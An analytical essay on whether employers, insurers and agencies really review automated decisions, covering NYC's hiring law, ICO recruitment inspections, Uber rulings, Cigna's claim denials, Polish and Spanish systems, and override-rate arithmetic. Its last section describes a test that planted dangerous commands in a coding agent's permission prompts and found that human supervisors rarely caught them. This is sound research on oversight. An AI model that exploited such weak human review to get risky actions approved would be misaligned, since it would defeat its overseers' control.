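The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues among the same companies. When auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

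But even these auditors learned little about the firms that had classified themselves as outside the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that offers help with bias audits, notes that all 32 companies had published such audits. The 17 issues therefore concern how well employers complied when they had already accepted that the law might apply to them.

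The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because most complaints go astray and applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives a score. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), by lawyers who advise employers, describes a system that often depends on employers to identify themselves. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could reveal how managers treat the scores. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

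### Government inventories

US federal agencies also classify their own AI uses. They publish inventories of these uses, and an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires them to identify those that are high-impact. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency can't avoid the label just by adding a human approver, so the label is harder to avoid than under "solely automated" tests. But the agency itself judges whether an output is a principal basis, and it can still describe the output as one minor input among many.

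New York City keeps a similar list of its agencies' tools. City & State (2026) reports that the state Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report what they use. The city replied that its latest list had a record number of tools. That increase could reflect wider use of AI or just better reporting.

### One hiring tool under eight definitions

The red, amber and green recruitment tool shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose two managers use the same software. One clicks through the red applicants without opening their answers, as in the ICO's example. The other reads every answer but gives the score more weight than anything else.

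Two further state laws help to complete the comparison. Washington Legal Foundation explains that Connecticut will cover hiring tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision from October 2027, and that Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use in employment decisions since January 2026, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. The likely results are:

| Definition | Manager clicks through the reds | Manager reads every answer but favours the score |
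|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated | Not solely automated, unless a bought-in score effectively settles the result |
| UK, Article 22A | Solely automated | Meaningful human involvement |
| UK, intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| California, from January 2027 | Covered | Not covered |
| New York City | Covered | Covered |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Covered | Covered |
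| Illinois | Covered | Covered |
| US federal inventory | High-impact | High-impact |

An international employer with the careful manager could truthfully tell the UK regulator that people make its hiring decisions and tell New York applicants that it uses an automated decision tool. An employer with the careless manager should declare automation almost everywhere, but a head office that knows only the written procedure would make the same declarations as if the manager were careful. The table also treats each manager as consistent, but a real manager might usually read the answers and skip them when busy.

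### For and against a threshold

A clear line is useful because employers have to know whether to commission a bias audit before they start using a tool, and they couldn't decide that from an estimate that its effective autonomy will be about 60%. Definitions also keep out trivial software, as Local Law 144 does by expressly excluding spreadsheets and junk mail filters.

The exemption may also improve decisions. Suppose an employer with 10,000 applicants a year avoids the duties by having trained managers spend five minutes on each application and give the score only modest weight. That adds about 833 hours of human review, which could easily help applicants more than a notice few of them would find. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on these tools, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

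An employer can write the five-minute review into a procedure at almost no cost, and outsiders can't tell whether managers follow it. Actually doing the reviews would cost about $50,000 at $60 an hour. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $547,500 a year, so an employer that considered only money would do the reviews only if it expected at least a 9% chance of paying that maximum. A complaints line that loses three in four calls is unlikely to make an employer think the risk is that high.

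*Null Compliance* proposes defining tools by their purpose, so that the law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would then only have to report whether they have such a tool, a question they can answer much more reliably than whether it "substantially" assists anyone. But a careful employer would have the same duties as a careless one, so the law would no longer reward good review.

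The definition based on purpose is clearly better for measuring how widely firms use these tools. Which definition better protects applicants depends on whether somebody verifies the review. A law could combine the approaches by requiring every employer with a scoring tool to declare it, then easing the duties of those that prove their reviewers catch errors. California's rules come closest to specifying good review, but a reviewer could meet all three of their requirements without catching any errors.

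## What inspectors and courts found behind declared human review

Inspectors can ask employers to show how managers review each applicant, which goes further than asking on a questionnaire whether they do. The ICO did this during 2025 and published the results in *Recruitment rewired* in March 2026. Most of the employers regarded their tools as decision support, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

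### How the ICO tested the employers' answers

The *Introduction* to the ICO's report explains how its staff looked for employers likely to use automated recruitment tools. They searched the web, took names from case studies on more than ten suppliers' websites, and read privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. They contacted 37 employers across a range of sectors, suppliers and stages of recruitment, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their software from both the applicant's and the manager's side. Employers also sent in privacy notices, records of how they processed personal data, and the risk assessments that data protection law requires for such projects.

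After reviewing this material, the ICO judged that 16 of the 37 employers (43%), not necessarily the same 16 it met by video, were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates. It found no clear evidence of automated decisions at the rest. A reader could easily take the chapter on human involvement to mean that most employers were making automated decisions, because the ICO writes there that most claimed decision support but that "in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions".

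The share among employers using the tools is probably a little higher. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that some employers the ICO first contacted had already stopped using automated recruitment, but does not give the number.

Employers generally claimed human involvement because managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then selected candidates by hand. But they could not consistently show the ICO that anything stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers, and in some cases nobody intervened. It also decided that the work of specialists who help to design the scoring did not count as human involvement, because they finish it long before anyone applies.

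Employers that wrongly believed they made no automated decisions had not put in place the legal safeguards for such decisions, and their privacy notices didn't tell candidates that decisions might be automated. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO called a good basis to build on.

### One hiring round, counted by decision

The ICO assessed human involvement separately for each candidate. In the red, amber and green case, only some of the manager's decisions counted as meaningful human involvement. The ICO contrasts that manager with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with CVs and other material available, before deciding. That recruiter's involvement is meaningful for every candidate, including those ranked lowest.

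Counting by decision can change the picture completely. One company in the ICO's report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. The ICO gives no breakdown of their scores, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the company uses the three-colour tool and a manager must click to accept or reject each applicant:

| Score | Applicants | Manager reads the answers | Manager clicks without reading |
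|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Amber | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Red | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

Because a person acted on every application, the company could declare the process "100% human reviewed" and cite 10,000 clicks as evidence. Yet 75% of the decisions were solely automated. Reading every amber application would have reduced that share only to 60%, because most applicants were rated red.

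The manager may sincerely believe the declaration. Reading 2,500 applications at five minutes each takes about 208 hours, while the 7,500 clicks at two seconds each take about four hours. The manager therefore spends 98% of their working time on real review, and will probably remember the job that way when asked.

An inspector could make the same mistake by checking only the files of people the company hired. If all 100 successful applicants came from the group whose answers the manager read, a sample of their files would show careful human review in every case, while the evidence of automation would be in the files of rejected applicants.

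If the manager also missed half of the errors in the 2,500 applications they read, effective autonomy would rise from 75% to 87.5%, and the legal test would not capture the increase.

Ranking applicants can make the share of solely automated decisions even higher. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a tool that rejects everyone below a pass mark with a scripted email and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers and then reject the others by hand, without considering every application. The ICO classes both sets of rejections as solely automated, even though a person carried out the second, but it does not class decisions made after a face-to-face interview that way. If the company with 10,000 applicants had used such a ranking to choose 300 for interview, the other 9,700 would have received solely automated rejections, wherever it had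 set the pass mark.

### How far the recruitment findings reach

The 43% does not represent employers in general, because the ICO picked employers that already looked likely to use these tools. Participation was voluntary, but apparently no employer refused, since the meetings and correspondence add up to all 37 contacted. A more likely source of bias is that employers presented themselves well because the ICO had reserved the right to act on serious breaches, which would make 16 an undercount.

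Self-reported figures from other sources vary widely. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* cites a finding that 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. *Recruitment rewired* cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Both findings could be right, because the populations are so different. But recruiters may also find it easier to admit to automating a task such as rejections than to using automated decision-making, which is a legal category that carries duties.

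The ICO describes the exercise as "not an audit or investigation". Its evidence consists of explanations, demonstrations and compliance documents, and the ICO lists no log of which applications managers opened. Its conclusion that managers were unlikely to read the low scorers' answers is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given the volumes. The ICO published no counts of candidates or decisions. It looked at processes rather than outcomes, so its findings can't show whether any of the rejected people should have got through.

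The standard was a legal judgement, and two competent inspectors might apply it differently. They would agree about a manager who never opens the red files, but may disagree about one who spends fifteen seconds on each. The criteria in the ICO's guidance are whether the person has the authority, discretion and training to overturn the tool, and whether they avoid giving its recommendation disproportionate weight. The guidance sets no numerical threshold for "disproportionate".

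The legal test also leaves some automatic rejections out of the count. Many employers begin with yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the software rejects anyone who answers no. The ICO doesn't regard this as automated decision-making, because the software applies a fixed rule that a person set, without evaluating anything. That seems sensible for the right to work, but employers also use these questions for required skills and qualifications. An employer that stopped scoring experience and instead asked "Do you have two years' experience?" could reject many of the same people, still without human review, and report fewer automated decisions.

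### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's defence of its human review failed in court for lack of examples. Four drivers sued after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, Uber said that software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information. On paper this is more demanding than review by a manager with a dashboard, especially because both employees had to agree.

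De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that in 2021 the court found "meaningful human intervention" on the basis of Uber's explanation. In effect, the judges treated Uber's description of its process as evidence of what happened in practice.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, it held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had said that its risk team in Kraków investigated every case manually. But WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary notes that there were no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and temporary block, then decided their cases based on those conversations.

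The court found that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. The judges considered real human involvement plausible enough in the fourth case because that driver had been to a personal interview before the account closed. Uber declared the same procedure for all four, so a survey answer based on it would have been wrong about three of them.

The judgment is weaker evidence of how the risk team worked than it sounds, though. The judges decided that Uber had not provided enough evidence of human review, but they didn't watch the team at work or find records of employees clicking through alerts. The reviewers may have studied some files closely without phoning the driver, which would be a real review that left little trace. The two courts disagreed about the same arrangement largely because one accepted a description of it and the other wanted proof.

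The Court of Appeal also ruled that day on two requests for data, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* lists the kinds of decision across the three cases that met the legal test for automated decision-making, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability that a driver is committing fraud. Human review is harder to invoke as a defence for a system that matches passengers with drivers all day. WageIndicator records that the court in the Ola case had to consider whether the decisions affected drivers significantly, the other half of the legal test.

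The drivers won most of the information they wanted, but the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, argues for the broader reading that the Austrian regulator has adopted, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the narrow reading, a company that declares human review can use that declaration to withhold the information a driver would need to challenge it.

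### The 2026 fine and the missing total

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint, and its notice on the case, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

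Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes the company as saying its policies include human reviews. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation.

Uber's account of suspected fraud cases is compatible with the regulator's finding, because software could suspend a driver immediately while people review the case before any permanent closure. "We have human review" would accurately describe the final step, but the driver would already have lost income because of a decision no person made. Uber and the regulator contradict each other on permanent removals for low ratings.

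Even in this case, outsiders can't calculate what share of deactivations software decided, because they don't have the total or the number that somebody reviewed first. Uber says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the authority has not published a count of the drivers affected.

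### Systems missing from the list

The ICO and the Dutch authorities examined systems that were known to exist, but organisations can also fail to report a system at all. In New South Wales, Australia, the state Ombudsman funded a study of automated decision-making in state and local government. The study, *Automated decision-making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024), combined what agencies told the researchers with information from public sources.

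Agencies reported using or planning to use 275 systems, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision making in the NSW public sector*. A search of government websites, procurement records and other public material found another 702 potential tools, Cyber Daily reports. If all 702 were in use or planned, the agencies would have reported only 28% of the total.

The true share is probably higher. "Potential" matters here because a purchase record can show that an agency bought software without showing that anyone makes decisions with it. Many organisations also never answered, so some of the missing tools are due to non-response rather than wrong answers. IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive* reports that only 35 of the state's 128 local councils responded, and that 14 of those declared a total of 77 systems. Among state departments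 and agencies, 46 of the 77 that responded said they used or planned to use such systems.

The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, agreed with the researchers that voluntary public reporting "will not be sufficient" for continuing visibility, FST Media reports. Public records are an easy way to find systems that a survey missed, but they don't show whether an official reads the output before acting on it. They can therefore correct a list of systems but not the autonomy level recorded for each.

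### What inspection adds, and its price

Inspectors can apply one definition to every firm, whereas survey respondents each use their own. Inspectors can also follow up vague answers, ask for a case in which a reviewer disagreed with the software, and compare accounts from different points in the supply chain. The ICO audited suppliers of recruitment tools in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations (*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, ICO, 2026). Many of those suppliers did not design or market their tools for making decisions. The ICO did not find evidence that some employers were using them that way until it turned to the employers themselves.

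Investigating human review takes much longer than surveying firms about it. The ICO gathered its evidence from 37 employers over about eleven months. At that pace, it would need almost five years to cover the 196 firms in the 2026 survey of UK finance, although a larger team could go faster. The Uber case took longer still. French drivers complained in 2020 about practices that ended in 2022, and the Dutch regulator announced its fine in 2026. Court orders can also need enforcing. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling against the company in October 2023 for failing to comply. A finding that takes six years is useful to the drivers and to lawyers, but it doesn't show how autonomous a firm's systems are now.

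Supervisors who already have regular access to firms might do this with less effort. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) draws its examples of good and poor practice from supervisory work, contact with industry and programmes in which firms test AI. A compliance manager can learn from such examples what to look for, but not how common each practice is, because regulators choose examples that are instructive.

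Firms also behave differently when a regulator is watching. A manager who demonstrates a recruitment tool to the ICO will probably open the answers of a few applicants rated red, and may keep doing so conscientiously for the rest of the month. Records the software made before anyone announced an inspection avoid most of that problem.

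## What decision times and override rates reveal

Software often records when a reviewer signed off a case and whether they changed the result, and these records can cover every decision. Some of the best-known figures come from an American health insurer, Polish job centres and the Spanish police. In all three, a person formally approved the computer's result, so a survey respondent could have called the system "decision support".

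### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to review claims. The software checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it, and flags any mismatch for denial. A medical director, a doctor working for Cigna, then signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

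Former Cigna staff said the process made bulk denial the easiest option. Doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna sent each medical director a monthly scorecard that measured output by the cases they had cleared. ProPublica's report gives no count of the denials that doctors refused to sign.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out the positions of the company and the patients suing it. Even if it is right, the number of denials limits how long each review could have taken. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Forty working days of eight hours contain 1,152,000 seconds, so a doctor who did nothing else could have averaged at most 9.5 seconds per claim.

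Cigna's targets for other work were much longer. A 2024 report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, describes dashboards with a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve expensive care in advance, which some medical directors considered too short. At four minutes each, 121,000 claims would keep about 25 doctors busy for those two months.

The patients' lawsuit, which began in 2023, accuses Cigna's doctors of rubber-stamping denials. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the main claim for benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the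 parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Under the timetable the parties proposed, they would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can cover all affected customers, and the adequacy of the doctors' review would be addressed only after that.

### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the software answered eight of 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor interviewed the person and entered the other 16 answers. The software then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could change. Ministry figures from 2015 show that counsellors changed 0.58% of the proposed profiles.

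Accepting the profile was easier than changing it. To change it, a counsellor had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time, with an average of 234 unemployed people each. In December 2014, interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per required question. About a third of people received the third profile, which excluded them from almost all regular help, and nobody could appeal.

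However, the 0.58% leaves out much of the counsellors' influence, because they could steer the result through the answers they entered. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" for some homeless people. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and worked around it without openly correcting it. A log would record such a case as agreement with the computer, although the counsellor had in effect chosen the profile.

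The system ended in 2019. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that a later government withdrew it after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data protection standards. The paper puts corrections below 4%, so overrides may have become more common after the first year, but they remained rare.

### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

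When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, a police officer asks her questions and enters her answers into a program called VioGén. The program rates the risk of further violence from none to extreme, and this score determines how much protection the police give her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* notes that officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

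Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) relies on that figure eight years later, giving it in one place as a share of scores and in another as a share of police officers. If officers changed 5% of scores, every officer might be correcting one in twenty, but if 95% of officers never changed a score, they would be leaving every decision to the program. AlgorithmWatch's account supports reading the figure as a share of scores.

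The Spanish officers' 5% override rate is almost nine times the early Polish one, but that doesn't show they are better reviewers, because nobody outside the government knows how many scores were too low. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm. In January 2025, after officials faced questions about how well VioGén worked, the government announced a major overhaul (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

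### One override rate, very different reviewers

It is tempting to conclude from a rate of 0.58% or 5% that the reviewers were rubber-stamping. Some simple algebra shows why the rate alone can't establish that. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides anyway. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

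The first part of the sum counts corrections, and the second counts right answers that the reviewer changed. Three imaginary loan clerks can arrive at the same total:

| Clerk | Outputs that are wrong (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Right outputs overridden (*f*) | Override rate | Errors left standing per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error of a good model | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0 |
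| Catches few errors of a poor model | 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% | 17 |
| Changes 3% of a poor model's outputs at random | 20% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 19.4 |

A manager who sees only the 3% can't tell the first clerk from the third, who isn't reviewing anything.

A high override rate can also mislead, because it can look like careful review when it isn't. If a clerk overrode 30% of the poor model's outputs at random, 14 of the 20 errors per 100 would survive and 24 right answers would become wrong ones. The lender would have 38 mistakes per 100 loans instead of 20.

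### Error rates, appeals and reversals

An independent estimate of the error rate is the most useful evidence for telling whether a low override rate reflects rubber-stamping or an accurate system. Even if every override corrected an error, the share of errors that reviewers caught can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who overrode 0.58% of profiles caught at most 11.6% of the errors, and at least 88% took effect. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught every error. The claim that counsellors rubber-stamped the profiles therefore depends on evidence that the system made many more mistakes than they corrected.

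In Poland it is hard to say what counts as a mistake, because counsellors had no correct profile to compare with the computer's. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry tuned the formula to place about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the other two, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. (According to Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, the actual split was 65% in the middle profile and 2% and 33% in the others.) Lenders can identify some mistakes because borrowers eventually repay or default, although a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

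Appeals provide evidence of errors only in the denials that patients contest. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would contest a PxDx denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals against 300,000 denials. If half of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would know of 7,500 wrong denials, or 2.5% of the total. The 285,000 uncontested denials could include few errors or many, because former employees say that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it.

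The number of reversals also depends on who hears the appeal. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer judged it medically necessary. If the appeal had ended inside the company, the denial would have been counted as correct.

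Reversals are also one-sided, since people rarely appeal mistakes in their favour. To find its real error rate, a lender could have someone re-examine a random sample of files, including approvals, without seeing the original result.

### Review time and reading time

A short review time can show that nobody read the file. If a file takes at least a minute to read, a clerk who approves it in five seconds hasn't read it. A long review time can't show that somebody read the file, because a clerk who takes five minutes may have studied it or answered the phone.

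The minimum review time depends on what the reviewer needs to see. In the 2025 court filing, Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, which should take much less time than reading a full medical record. Even that seems impossible in 1.2 seconds, unless the doctor makes one decision for a whole group of claims. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 takes a minute, which might be enough to confirm that 50 claims for the same test all lack an accepted diagnosis code, but not to find a patient whose history justifies an exception.

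Averages hide how a reviewer divides their time. A clerk who spends one second on each of 95 easy claims and four minutes on each of five hard ones averages about 13 seconds, and may be doing an excellent job. If the average is 1.2 seconds, at most one claim in 200 could have received four minutes, even if the others took no time at all. An auditor should therefore ask for the time spent on each decision and check whether the reviewer slows down for difficult cases.

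Many systems record only how long the approval takes, whereas the Polish figures cover the interview that produced the data. If a counsellor rushes that interview, the software may correctly calculate a profile from wrong answers, and rechecking the score won't reveal the problem.

### Differences between reviewers

Comparing reviewers' override rates can help when the reviewers handle similar cases. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its clerks at random, and one clerk overrides 8% of the recommendations while another overrides 0.5%. Both receive about the same proportion of wrong recommendations, so at least one clerk must be missing errors or changing right answers. The lender can start by checking these two clerks' decisions, since the rates alone don't show which clerk is at fault.

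The Polish figures suggest large differences of this kind. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, but 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. If each counsellor had profiled 234 people, with the same 0.58% chance of changing each result, only about 26% of them would have made no changes, compared with the roughly 51% who made none. Part of the gap could be due to some counsellors interviewing far more people than others, but counsellors probably also differed in how willing they were to contradict the computer.

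A reviewer's behaviour can also change with their workload. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, repeats Eticas's conclusion that Spanish officers raised fewer scores when they felt overworked. Women are in no less danger when the police are busy, so if this is right, the workload probably made officers miss cases they would otherwise have caught. The evidence is thin, since Eticas, in its own report, presents the point as an earlier author's suggestion.

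Override rates can differ between offices for reasons that have little to do with how diligent the staff are. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that research has concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too heavily on computers. It adds policy, organisational, professional and technological factors. A counsellor whose manager discourages changes may leave a profile alone even after spotting a mistake, which gives the system the same effective autonomy as if the counsellor had never looked.

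### When fast approval makes sense

Cigna argues that its doctors can make good decisions quickly because evidence-based policies already specify when each test is necessary. It also says PxDx speeds up payment for claims with the right codes. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every claim by hand would require many more doctors and make medicine more expensive.

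In 2014 Cigna was considering whether to add a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then, it had paid every claim for the test without review. It expected to turn down about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way cost a few hundred dollars. A careful review of each claim would have cost more than it saved, so the realistic options were to pay or refuse claims without looking at them.

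Quick approval is reasonable when most cases are easy and the reviewer can recognise the ones that aren't. Cigna's argument is weak on the second condition, because a doctor who doesn't open the file is unlikely to notice an unusual patient. Mistakenly refusing a claim also costs the insurer nothing unless the patient appeals, while the patient has to pay the bill.

Even where the argument works, it is better as a defence of automation than as evidence of human review. If the coverage policy already determines the answer, the doctor's signature adds very little, so the software's effective autonomy is high even if every denial is correct. An insurer could openly say that software applies the policy and doctors hear appeals, but the plaintiffs allege that Cigna told its customers that physicians would decide what was medically necessary.

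### Staff who resisted a faulty score

People sometimes correct a computer's mistakes in ordinary work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the most serious as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

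A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, against about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest that staff judged well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that range.

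The staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but their choices followed its scores more closely afterwards, so they weren't simply ignoring it. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

They were less successful with false alarms. Staff overrode the label, meaning they did not investigate, for 34% of all the reports that the tool displayed as mandatory and 43% of those that had the label only because of a miscalculation. Most of the false labels therefore still led to an investigation, and staff rejected them only somewhat more often than mandatory labels in general, although an auditor would probably be very pleased with a 34% override rate. Overriding a correct label wasn't necessarily a mistake, since staff also had to consider matters that the score left out, such as recent investigations and the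 resources available.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why these staff could resist a bad score. They had heard the call themselves and could look up the county's records, which were still correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Cigna doctors signing batches of denials had no patient records on screen, so there is little reason to expect the same results from them.

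The study has limits. The recalculated score is only a better estimate of risk, and staff may have reacted to something worrying in a call without suspecting that the original score was wrong. The researchers also couldn't vary the working conditions to find out which of them mattered. But the fault gave them a set of outputs they knew to be wrong, which an override rate alone doesn't provide. Organisations without such a fault would have to plant errors themselves, as experimenters do.

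## Experiments that test whether reviewers catch errors

A planted error is a wrong output that a tester slips into a reviewer's work, without letting it do harm, to see whether the reviewer notices. The tester can measure the catch rate directly because they already know which outputs are wrong.

Without planted errors, a lender has to look for the errors a clerk missed afterwards, by waiting for defaults or asking a second clerk to recheck a sample of approved files. The second clerk will probably miss some of the same well-hidden errors, which makes the first clerk's catch rate look too high.

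A test also needs correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people work with AI, argues that testers must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of this kind on people supervising a programming agent. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission prompts displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

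Only 143 of the 1,053 testers stopped the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The standard error is √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053), or about 1.1 percentage points. This gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 points, so the true rate for testers like these is probably between 11.5% and 15.7%.

The catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the size of these groups, but even if only 100 testers had reached 50 prompts, the margin of error on the 5% would be about four points, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of them probably for harmless commands. If the testers had similar habits, those with a 5% catch rate did little better than someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random.

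The drop is what one would expect from approval fatigue, the tendency to approve with less and less thought as requests pile up. It doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause, because the article doesn't mention placing the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Each tester saw only one error, so the study can't show whether one tester in seven is careful or every tester is careful one time in seven. A firm could solve the first problem by choosing better reviewers, but it would have to change the work itself to solve the second.

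The test environment probably lowered the catch rate, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance, or none, in experiments where experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that many participants in other experiments had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle bug. These effects push the rate in opposite directions, so 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate for professional programmers, let alone for loan clerks.

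Anthropic also had a product to promote. In the article, it announces that an automatic check will replace most permission prompts by default, and a low human catch rate supports that decision. The vendor recorded the responses, but Anthropic published the results. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real", though this is informed opinion, not a replication. The post reproduces a chart whose caption calls the participants "paid developers", while Anthropic's text calls them testers. Their background matters because a person who doesn't recognise a destructive command can't catch it by reading more carefully.

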